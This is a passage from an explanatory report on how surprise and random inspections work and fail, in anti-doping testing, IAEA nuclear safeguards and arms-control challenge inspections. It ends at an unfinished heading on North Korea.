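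WADA also asked athletes about dropping the training location from the filing. Most who answered said this would make it easier to keep their information accurate. WADA kept the requirement, partly because testers would otherwise have to rely more on visiting athletes where they sleep, which would make tests more predictable.

### Positive tests and actual doping

Worldwide, 0.78% of samples tested positive in 2024, according to WADA figures in the *Activity Report 2025* (2026) from AFLD, the French anti-doping agency. In 2023, laboratories analysed 288,865 samples and 0.80% tested positive, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

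These are shares of samples, not athletes. The International Testing Agency (2026), which runs testing for many sports, collected 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes in 2025, or about 2.4 each. If tested athletes everywhere averaged that many and every positive sample came from a different athlete, about 1.9% of the athletes tested would have had a positive result. Some of those who tested positive would have had a medical exemption for the drug.

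Estimates of actual doping are much higher. Most fall between 5% and 18%, according to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, a 2025 simulation study, though some are higher.

The share of positive tests is also a poor way to compare countries. In 2024, 3.6% of tests by India's national agency were positive, compared with 0.2% of China's (43 of 24,214 samples), according to *India tops world body's doping numbers again* (Srivastava, 2025). Indian athletes may dope more, or the Indian agency may be better at choosing whom to test and when.

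### Asking athletes in secret

The highest well-known estimates of doping come from a 2011 survey of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year.

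To encourage honest answers, the researchers used a method that hides which question each athlete answered. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) describes how athletes were asked on a tablet to think of someone whose date of birth they knew, without naming the person. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered question A, whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered question B, whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The tablet recorded only "yes" or "no".

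A "yes" could therefore mean only that the athlete's sister was born on 4 March. But the researchers know roughly how many people answer each question. Suppose 1,200 athletes take part. About a third of them, 400, answer the birthday question, and about 200 of those say "yes". If 549 athletes say "yes" in total, the other 349 must come from the 800 who answered the doping question, so about 44% of that group admit doping.

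The method works only if athletes follow the instructions. If every athlete had answered the birthday question to avoid the doping question, half would have said "yes", and the estimated doping rate would have been 50% even if nobody doped.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection and another about the birthdays. In countries where many births go unrecorded, official forms often give 1 January as the date of birth. Anyone who thinks of a person with that birthday will answer question A and say "yes", which raises the estimate. But this alone could turn a true rate of 21% into 44% only if more than a fifth of the athletes had thought of such a person.

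The 21% comes from a second survey of the same athletes at the world championships. It showed them five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. Petróczi and colleagues estimated from the answers that 21.2% had doped, with a plausible range of about 10% to 33%. They also estimated that 32% of the athletes hadn't followed the instructions and had probably picked a low number because it seemed safe.

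The second method has problems too. At the Pan-Arab Games, it suggested that only 8.6% of athletes had used herbal, mineral or vitamin supplements in the past year, while the first method suggested about 70%, in line with other research. When testers asked athletes about the previous three days, about 37% listed supplements or similar products. Ulrich and colleagues think many athletes lost count while adding up the true statements in their heads. When the researchers allow for this, the same answers from the world championships give a doping rate of at least 37%. They now describe their result there as "at least 30%".

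The supplement question is good evidence that athletes understood the first method, but it can't show that they answered the doping question honestly, since they had little reason to hide taking vitamins. Petróczi and colleagues cite a third source, blood data from 569 endurance athletes at Daegu, which suggested that 18% of them had manipulated their blood.

Only 0.5% of the official tests at the same championships were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review. The table compares the four figures.

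| Evidence from the 2011 world championships | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official tests | Positive tests at the event | 0.5% |
| Blood data | Blood doping among endurance athletes | 18% |
| Survey with five statements | Any doping in the past year | 21% |
| Survey with two questions | Any doping in the past year | 44% |

An athlete who doped in spring and passed a test in August could correctly be counted in the surveys but not in the first row, so part of the gap exists because the numbers measure different things. The true share of dopers is uncertain by a factor of two or more, but even the lower estimates suggest that tests at the event missed most of them. The data are 15 years old, and no later survey of this kind at the world championships shows whether doping has become less common.

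### Why frequent tests can still miss doping

*Anti-Doping Systems in Sports are Doomed to Fail* (Hermann and Henneberg, 2014) estimates an athlete's risk of being caught. In its main example, an athlete dopes once a week with a drug that stays detectable for 48 hours, and the laboratory finds the drug in 40% of the samples that contain it. The estimated chance of detection is 2.9% per test and about 34% over a year with 12 tests.

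Their formula understates the chance of catching an athlete because it counts the number of tests twice. It multiplies the chance that a test would find the drug by the number of tests per week to get the chance of detection in a single test, then uses the number of tests again to get the figure for the year. If the tests are counted only once, an athlete who is detectable for two days out of seven has a 2/7 × 40%, or 11.4%, chance of being caught by each test. The chance of getting through 12 such tests is 0.886^12, or about 23%, so the athlete has a 77% chance of being caught.

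The chance of catching a doping athlete depends heavily on how long the drug stays detectable. The table gives this chance for someone who dopes once a week, still assuming that the laboratory finds the drug in 40% of the samples that contain it.

| Drug stays detectable for | One test | Three tests a year | Twelve tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3% | 8% | 29% |
| 48 hours | 11% | 31% | 77% |
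| A week or more | 40% | 78% | Nearly 100% |

Agencies have to plan at least three tests a year for each athlete in the registered pool. With three tests a year, an athlete who switches from a drug in the bottom row to one in the top row cuts the risk of being caught by about 90%. At an 8% risk, the deterrence condition requires the athlete's loss from a ban to be more than 11 times the gain from a year of doping.

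The 40% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from research on growth hormone, and tests for other drugs can be much better or worse. The table also assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the drug. If the laboratory has no method for detecting a particular drug, taking twelve samples instead of one won't help.

Hermann and Henneberg also suggest that in a sport where 2.9% of samples are positive, which is close to the figure for darts, the vast majority of athletes may be doping. That conclusion relies on their figure of a 2.9% chance that a single test catches a doping athlete. With an 11% chance, the same result would imply that about a quarter of athletes dope. Worldwide, if 15% of athletes dope and 0.78% of samples are positive, the chance is only about 5%.

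### How evasion became systematic

Athletes can shorten the detection window by taking smaller doses more often, called *micro-dosing*. Hermann and Henneberg cite research in which this cut the window for EPO to as little as 12 hours. In *Racing Clean in a Tainted World*, British distance runners who described themselves as clean said that such methods were still impossible to detect and that testers more often caught careless dopers. They also complained that testers rarely visited training camps.

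Long gaps between tests help evaders even more than short detection windows do. Hermann and Henneberg quote Gerard Vroomen, a former head of a professional cycling team, who said in 2011 that he hadn't heard of any rider giving a blood passport sample between the end of the 2010 Tour de France and the following April. A member of the expert panel that reviewed riders' passports confirmed that some of the passports had significant gaps.

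The limit of three failures also leaves room for evasion. An athlete who is detectable two days out of seven could avoid the tester on those days and answer the door on the others. If all tests come during the chosen hour, an athlete tested three times a year has only a 2% chance of reaching the limit, because all three tests would have to fall on detectable days. With 12 tests a year, the chance rises to 71%. More frequent testing therefore makes this strategy much riskier, but it also raises the risk of a ban for an honest athlete with a chaotic schedule.

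A tip-off makes all of this unnecessary. Lance Armstrong's former teammates on the US Postal cycling team told the US Anti-Doping Agency that the team often seemed to know when testers were coming. Even a short warning can give an athlete time to dilute their blood with a saline drip or leave by the back door.

Russia went further by corrupting the laboratory. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that the Moscow laboratory had hidden positive results for years. When a first screening found a drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry, and if the ministry decided to protect the athlete, the laboratory reported the sample as negative.

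Covering up doping was harder at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts worked in the laboratory. At night, staff passed protected athletes' samples through a hole in the wall to a neighbouring room. Security service officers, who had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from the cover-up. Russian officials have denied that the state ran a doping programme.

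A protected athlete had almost no chance of being caught, so more surprise visits would not have helped. Random selection works against evaders who don't know when the inspector will come, but not against those who control what the inspector reports. To address this, the 2027 Code tightens the rules on independence. According to WADA's guide, people who help manage a national sports body can't also take part in the work of the national anti-doping agency.

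### Looking for effects instead of drugs

The *athlete biological passport*, which cycling introduced in 2008, gets around short detection windows by looking for a drug's effects on the body. An agency takes repeated samples from an athlete and tracks measures such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the share of young red blood cells. A separate part of the passport tracks natural steroids in urine. Software uses the athlete's earlier results to calculate a normal range, and experts review any readings outside it.

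Suppose healthy men have between 13 and 17 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood, and one runner has had between 14.5 and 15 in ten samples. A reading of 16.5 would be normal for another man but suspicious for him. If he used EPO and then stopped, his body would make fewer new red cells for a while because it already had too many. An unusually low share of young cells can therefore reveal EPO use after the drug has gone.

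The passport can lead to a ban without a positive test, and agencies also use it to decide whom to test next and when. But altitude training and illness can change the same measures, so experts have to rule out innocent explanations. Athletes who take small doses can also try to stay within their own normal range. Blood data suggested that 18% of endurance athletes at the 2011 world championships had doped, compared with 15% at the 2013 championships. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't clear evidence of a decline.

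### Testing old samples again

An agency can also store a sample and test it again when laboratories have better methods. Under the 2027 testing standard, agencies can store samples for up to 10 years and should give priority to those from medallists, record-breakers and athletes who did unexpectedly well, among others. An athlete who dopes in 2027 therefore risks being caught by a test developed as late as 2037.

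The International Olympic Committee retested stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics and caught more than 100 athletes, most of whom had passed the original tests. Many were caught with a newer method that could detect traces of certain steroids for much longer after use.

Retesting stored samples raises the chance of detection without more visits, but the punishment comes late. An athlete who loses a medal eight years later may already have retired and spent the prize money. Retesting also works only if the agency took a sample while the drug or its traces were still in the body, and it can't find drugs if somebody has swapped the athlete's urine for clean urine. McLaren's team still found evidence of tampering in the stored samples from Sochi, because the bottles were scratched and the urine had salt levels that no human body could produce.

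### Who exposed the biggest cases

Since tests are expensive, agencies also try to aim them at the athletes most likely to dope. One American survey found that doping was no more common in sports that the national agency considered high-risk than in others. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* suggests that extra tests in those sports may have reduced doping there. But the survey would have found the same thing if the agency had misjudged which sports were risky.

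The best leads often come from people inside a doping scheme. The table shows how five of the best-known cases came to light.

| Case | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| East Germany's state doping programme | Secret files that researchers obtained after the Berlin Wall fell |
| Festina cycling team, 1998 | Customs officers found drugs in a team car |
| BALCO, an American laboratory supplying athletes, 2003 | An anonymous informant provided a syringe of the drug |
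| Lance Armstrong and US Postal, 2012 | Former teammates testified |
| Russia, 2014 to 2016 | A runner, her husband and then the head of the Moscow laboratory spoke out |

Tests alone weren't enough in the BALCO case because the athletes used THG, a steroid that no laboratory was looking for. *Current anti-doping policy* recounts that Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles could develop a test only after it received a syringe of the drug. WADA itself has written that "testing has not proven to be particularly effective in detecting dopers/cheats", as quoted by the economist Wolfgang Maennig.

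These cases exaggerate the advantage of informants. A large conspiracy involves many people who could talk, while an athlete who buys drugs alone online may have only the tester to fear. Most cases are much smaller. Tests produced 2,301 positive findings in 2023, according to SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases As Testing Numbers Increased*.

Testing also helped turn some athletes into informants. Floyd Landis, the teammate whose accusations in 2010 set off the investigation of Armstrong, had lost his own Tour de France title after a positive test. Yuliya Stepanova, the Russian runner, was serving a ban for suspicious passport readings when she began secretly recording coaches and other athletes.

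The 2027 Code gives athletes who have been caught more reason to talk. An agency will be able to suspend up to 15% of a ban in return for valuable information, even if the information falls short of the "substantial assistance" that can already earn a larger reduction. Agencies will also no longer have to reveal confidential sources during WADA investigations. This should reassure informants who fear a leak, but it will make it harder for WADA to check whether an agency's source exists.

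## How do nuclear inspectors use short-notice random inspections?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, including uranium and plutonium, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), much as top athletes must tell testers where they will be. IAEA inspectors then check that none of the material is missing. These checks, known as *safeguards*, are also meant to make early detection likely enough to deter states from diverting material to weapons.

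Around 2022, the IAEA had about 275 regularly deployed inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its standard 1972 agreement with states lets it make some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling" (quoted in the IAEA's glossary).

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to check

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to at most 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage by passing uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Pipes connect the centrifuges into groups called *cascades*. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending largely on how the operator connects the cascades.

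*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates how quickly an operator could switch from making reactor fuel to making weapons-grade uranium. Its hypothetical plant can fuel about 30 reactors and has eight units of ten cascades each. The operator repipes one unit so that nine cascades enrich uranium from 5% to about 34% and the tenth takes it to 94%. The other seven units continue to make 5% uranium, which feeds the altered unit.

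If the plant starts with ten days' production of 5% enriched uranium in storage, it can make 17 *significant quantities* of weapons-grade uranium in a month, compared with 12 without the stored uranium. One significant quantity contains about 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb.

Goldston and colleagues present these figures only as a rough guide. The figures use round numbers for the centrifuges' performance and leave out the time needed to change the pipes and get the cascades running steadily, which might take days. But the IAEA aims to detect production of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and this plant could make that much about every two days.

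Operators also have good reasons to keep visitors out, because centrifuge designs are commercial secrets and could help another country build its own enrichment plant. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to these plants for more than a decade.

### Two hours' notice

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled the dispute in 1983. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. They agreed on *limited-frequency unannounced access*, under which operators must let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request.

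In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) report that the project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at plants up to about a quarter the size of the one Goldston and colleagues imagined. Inspectors would also make 12 to 15 routine visits a year to the rest of the plant. They can ask to see the cascade halls during a routine visit or at a completely unexpected time.

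Inspectors inside an enrichment plant's cascade hall look for new pipes or equipment, compare the hall with reference photographs, and measure the enrichment of the uranium in the pipes, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). They also wipe surfaces to collect particles, which can reveal highly enriched uranium. The photographs stay at the plant, in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed. The operator can hide sensitive equipment behind covers or keep inspectors to an agreed route, and usually doesn't allow the IAEA to install cameras in the hall.

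Two hours is probably too short for an operator to put altered pipes back as they were. The infrequency of visits is a bigger weakness. Even with 12 visits a year on random days, the chance of a visit in any given week is only about 21%, and the plant in the example could make four significant quantities in a week. Some countries also don't allow these visits at night, on weekends or on holidays, so an operator may know on Friday evening that nobody will come until Monday.

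### The mailbox

Inspectors also have to check that an operator isn't diverting ordinary reactor-grade uranium, which it could enrich further elsewhere. Many of the large cylinders that hold this uranium arrive and leave between inspections. The *mailbox* method lets inspectors draw conclusions about all the cylinders from a few random visits.

1. Every day, the operator records the contents of new cylinders in a tamper-resistant computer, the mailbox, and can't change the entries later.
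2. The operator keeps each cylinder on site for an agreed number of days.
3. Inspectors arrive at a random time, open the mailbox and choose cylinders at random from the list.
4. They weigh and measure these cylinders and compare the results with the entries.

The operator must decide whether to file a false entry in the mailbox before knowing if anyone will check it, like a taxpayer filing a return. Without the mailbox, an operator could correct the records when inspectors appeared. Cylinders that left before the inspectors arrived had the same chance of being checked as those still there, so inspectors can use the results to draw conclusions about both.

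Short-notice random inspections can also replace simultaneous inspections at plants that make reactor fuel. The IAEA uses simultaneous inspections to catch plants that borrow each other's uranium.

The IAEA tried the mailbox for six months in 1993 at a Westinghouse reactor-fuel plant in the United States. According to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, plant staff made daily declarations about cylinders of uranium and finished fuel assemblies. Inspectors made eight unannounced visits, most of them directly after travelling from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, and checked both the cylinders and the assemblies. The trial tested whether the method was practical, but it couldn't show whether the method would catch or deter a cheat, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and no reason to divert reactor fuel.

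#### Brookhaven's plan for enrichment plants

Boyer and colleagues, at the US Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposed using the mailbox at enrichment plants too. They calculated how often inspectors would have to visit, and how long the operator would have to hold each cylinder, for a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235, the significant quantity for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

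| Random inspections a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

In every row, the number of visits times the holding time is about 200, so halving the visits roughly doubles the holding time. Operators want to ship their product quickly and the IAEA wants to save on travel, so Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits would suit both.

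The plan was also meant to catch operators who secretly enrich undeclared uranium. The operator would record each cylinder in the mailbox when connecting it to the plant or disconnecting it, and inspectors would look for unrecorded cylinders. Two hours is long enough to disconnect and hide a cylinder, so cameras would monitor the connection points as soon as the IAEA announced a visit.

In their example, an operator secretly uses a fifth of a plant's capacity and needs 19 days to make one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. It avoids the two weeks of the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. With r random visits, the chance that at least one falls during the secret production is

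1 − (1 − 19/351)^r,

which first exceeds 50% at 13 visits. If the visits were evenly spaced and the operator knew the dates, there would be 27 days between them, and it could fit all 19 days of production into one gap. The same 13 visits would then have no chance of catching it.

An operator that works faster is harder to catch. If it needed only 10 days, the IAEA would have to make 24 random visits for the same 50% chance of catching it.

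### How many items should inspectors check?

Suppose an operator has falsified a share f of a very large number of items. Each random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a genuine one, so the chance that n checks find at least one falsified item is

**1 − (1 − f)^n.**

If 1% of the items are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false item. The chance is about the same for a million items as for 10,000. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

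When there are fewer items, each check rules out a noticeable share of them, and inspectors need fewer checks. The IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items the operator would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a plant has 200 cylinders containing 15 kg of uranium-235 each, so that the operator would have to empty five to get 75 kg. Inspectors need to check 26 cylinders for a 50% chance of finding an empty one, and 74 for a 90% chance.

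Inspectors have to choose items at random. IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide, sets the aim that all the uranium entering and leaving a plant be available for checking and that inspectors verify at least 20% of it at random. Checking every fifth cylinder would cover the same share, but an operator who noticed the pattern could safely falsify the four in between.

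#### When the formula is too optimistic

The formulas assume that inspectors always recognise a falsified item when they check it. If they recognise only half of the falsified items they check, 300 checks have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of detecting falsification when 1% of items are falsified.

An operator can exploit this by removing a little uranium from many cylinders. In the example above, it could get 75 kg by taking 2.5% from each of the 200 cylinders. A measurement with a 5% margin of error could easily miss a shortfall that small. The IAEA therefore combines quick measurements, which can find empty or half-empty cylinders, with more precise laboratory tests of fewer samples.

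An operator might not need to falsify any records to divert uranium. No plant can measure its uranium perfectly, so the records always differ somewhat from what is there. Suppose measurement errors typically make this difference about 50 kg (one standard deviation), and the IAEA investigates only if it exceeds 100 kg. If the operator removes 75 kg and honestly records it as unaccounted for, the difference will exceed 100 kg only about 31% of the time. Better measurements would help detect this, but checking more cylinders for false entries would not, because there are none to find.

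Inspectors also can't find unlisted material by sampling from the list. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme near sites that the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

### The surprise visit to Fordow

In November 2022 Iran started enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow, an underground plant, using two connected cascades of 166 centrifuges each. Iran declared how it had connected them, and the IAEA began inspecting the plant more often.

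Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. When they returned unannounced on 21 January, they found the cascades connected in a substantially different way, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran then said it had made the change on 16 January, after the inspectors' visit that day. The IAEA told Iran that it should have declared the change in advance.

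Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the inspector had misinterpreted what he saw, according to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*. The Iranian Foreign Ministry said the November declaration had already covered every way of operating the cascades. But Iran gave the IAEA an updated description of the plant after the inspection, which supports the view that the earlier description was incomplete.

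Iran may have made the change that day because it expected a gap before the next visit, as nursing homes do after an inspection, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Inspectors returned five days later. If the IAEA had been making one unannounced visit a month, the change could have gone unnoticed for weeks, or Iran could have reversed it before anyone saw it.

On 22 January, inspectors made a scheduled monthly visit and took samples that contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%. Iran attributed these to unintended fluctuations, and a later IAEA test of the cylinder collecting the plant's product showed enrichment of no more than 60%. Inspectors could detect the particles on a scheduled visit because they are hard to remove completely. Surprise matters more for evidence that an operator can remove quickly, such as an undeclared cylinder.

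Frequent inspections at Fordow detected Iran's change but did not deter it. The immediate consequences were a letter, public criticism and more inspections. Under the deterrence condition, a high chance of detection does little to deter evasion if the penalty is small.

### Monitoring without inspectors

Instruments can monitor a plant between visits. Goldston and colleagues describe a device that attaches to a pipe and measures the enrichment of the gas inside. Their hypothetical plant would need 24, three for each unit. Other devices would weigh cylinders while they are connected to the plant, or measure their contents before they leave, so the operator could ship them without waiting for an inspector.

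Together these instruments should detect if an operator diverts one unit to making bomb material, because the normal flow through that unit would stop. But the operator could explain the stoppage as maintenance. If this happened often, the IAEA couldn't afford to send inspectors every time. Goldston and colleagues suggest further devices that could detect work on the pipes, such as electronic seals, sensors for leaking gas, and cameras whose software reports changes without sending out pictures.

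To protect secrets, each instrument might send only two bits of information every six hours, one showing whether it was working and the other whether someone needed to come and look. If several independent instruments signalled a problem, the IAEA could demand access to the cascade halls within two hours.

False alarms would have to be extremely rare. The 24 enrichment monitors alone would send about 35,000 reports a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, the IAEA would have to deal with about 35 a year, roughly three times the maximum number of cascade-hall visits that the Hexapartite project expected at a smaller plant.

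Continuous monitoring is also easy to interrupt, and the resulting gaps in the records are hard to fill. Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to some of its monitoring data in February 2021. In June 2022, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and an enrichment monitor at Iran's request. A second IAEA report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), concluded that even if Iran cooperated fully again, the IAEA couldn't reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made during the interruption. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants, which is how they found the change at Fordow. But inspections also depend on the state's cooperation, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its main enrichment sites since June 2025.

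A remote monitor can detect a change within hours, but it measures only certain things in places the operator knows about. Inspectors may arrive weeks too late, but they can notice a new pipe or an unexpected cylinder that no instrument was set up to detect. Boyer and colleagues also want inspectors to keep visiting plants with remote monitoring to make sure that the checks are authentic.

The IAEA would still need to make some random visits when no alarm has gone off, in case an operator has learned to fool the instruments. OSHA similarly inspects some workplaces that report few injuries.

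## Why are challenge inspections in arms control so rarely used?

Routine nuclear inspections, including those that use the mailbox method, mainly cover sites a state has declared. A state that wants to cheat could use a site inspectors don't know about.

Choosing sites at random wouldn't help much. If a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a small chemical weapons plant, inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 0.2% chance of picking the right one, so they need a tip. In 2002, for example, an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which routine inspections had not revealed.

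Challenge inspections let states act on tips about possible violations. The strongest version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, calls this provision its most significant feature. But no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

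### From request to report

Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, urges members to try to settle their doubts by talking first, but they keep the right to request an inspection.

1. The accuser sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, giving the site and the suspected violation.
2. The Council has 12 hours to block the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This takes three quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part.
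3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land.
4. Within 12 hours of the landing, the state must start recording which vehicles leave the site. Within 36 hours, it must bring the inspectors to the perimeter. If it objects to the perimeter in the request, the two sides have up to 72 more hours to agree on another.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours to inspect the site, unless the state agrees to extend the visit.
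6. They deliver a preliminary report within 72 hours of their return and a final one within 30 days. The Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right. An accuser that did may have to pay some of the costs.

States get 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, and inspectors can take up to five days from that notice to get in. At routine inspections, they reach the site within 12 hours of landing, according to an American Chemical Society guide. Five days is long enough to remove barrels and documents, but probably not to dismantle a production line and clean every trace of chemicals from the drains.

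Inside the site, managed access allows the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking for substances listed in the convention. The state can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If one of 20 buildings contains a weapons laboratory and inspectors may choose five, they have a 25% chance of picking it. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it isn't hiding a violation.

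### Why nobody has asked

The Council's power to block requests probably doesn't explain why challenge inspections are so rare. An inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it, so a few powerful allies can't protect a state from one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, instead requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection.

A more likely reason is that governments fear raising a false alarm. In 1993, before the chemical weapons treaty took effect, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, and the episode still comes up in Chinese complaints about American intelligence.

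An inspection may fail to find proof even when the accusation is right. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60% chance that a site is making weapons, and that an inspection would find proof half the time if it is. The inspection then has only a 30% chance of finding proof. If it finds none, the state should still think there is a 43% chance of a violation, but the accused state will say that the inspectors have cleared it.

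A request can also reveal how the accuser knows about the site. If only a few people know what happens in a building, the accused state can use the request to work out where to look for an informant. The accused may also retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser's military laboratories. In 1998 the US Congress authorized the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which makes it awkward for the United States to insist that others accept one.

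Syria is a useful test of these explanations. It joined the convention in 2013, but OPCW investigations later showed that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

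The three governments probably held back from requesting a challenge inspection for fear that it would find nothing. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre in Barzah, in 2017 and reported no banned activity there. The governments can't have been unwilling to make an accusation or reveal which sites they suspected, since they did both when they dropped the bombs. OPCW members also had a less confrontational option, because the fact-finding mission for Syria, set up in 2014, could investigate reported attacks without a state requesting a challenge inspection.

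### Could an unused right still deter?

Supporters can argue that challenge inspections have never been used because they deter cheating. A government that knows inspectors could turn up anywhere may decide not to build a secret weapons plant, and then other states have no reason to request an inspection.

The lack of requests for challenge inspections doesn't tell us whether the threat of inspection deters cheating. We would see the same lack of requests if the threat deterred everyone or if states cheated and nobody dared to accuse them. The near absence of positive MDMA tests among American federal workers is ambiguous in the same way.

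The record is also short. Suppose members have had serious suspicions ten times since 1997. If they had a 25% chance of requesting an inspection each time, there would still be a 6% chance of no requests. So a potential violator can't rule out a request the next time members have serious suspicions, and even a small risk could deter a state with little to gain from chemical weapons.

Still, the public cases count against a strong deterrent effect. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly while every other member had the right to demand an inspection. The United States has for years accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention without requesting one either. A government watching this should lower its estimate of the chance that a secret site will be inspected. Syria was fighting a civil war with Russian support, though, so the threat of inspection may work better on less desperate governments.

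### Inspections without accusations

New START, the 2011 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, avoided the problem of accusations by letting each side make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without giving a reason. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for other sites, such as storage depots.

Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice that they were coming, but named the base only after landing. At a missile base, they could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

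The two countries had made 328 inspections by March 2020, when they stopped because of the pandemic. That was nearly all the inspections allowed by their combined quota of 36 a year. The contrast with the chemical weapons treaty suggests that states are much more willing to inspect when a visit doesn't imply an accusation and the other side gets the same number of inspections.

But these inspections covered only declared bases. To find undeclared missiles, both countries relied mainly on satellites, which can spot a missile silo much more easily than a chemical laboratory. A quota can cover undeclared places too. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states inspected areas of each other's territory for undeclared military activity for decades, and each had to accept up to three such inspections a year.

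The quota also couldn't prevent a refusal. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it would not allow inspections to resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START. The United States declared this a violation and stopped sharing some of its own data, but it couldn't make Russia reopen its bases. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

### No-notice visits in Iraq

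UN inspectors had far stronger powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and Iraq remained under heavy sanctions while they worked.

Iraq responded with organised concealment. Its security services moved documents and equipment from site to site and tried to find out where inspectors were going next. In June 1991, inspectors arrived at a base as trucks were leaving with equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks. In Baghdad that September, inspectors found documents about the nuclear weapons programme. When they refused to hand over the documents, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

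Surprise clearly helped in both cases, because the trucks would have been gone a few hours later. The inspectors also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from them for four years. It admitted much of what it had hidden only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

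Iraq's obstruction also misled outsiders. After inspectors left in December 1998, many governments assumed Iraq was still hiding weapons. After the United States invaded in 2003, its search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam had reasons to obstruct inspectors even without weapons, including the wish to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had any.

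### The demand that North Korea refused

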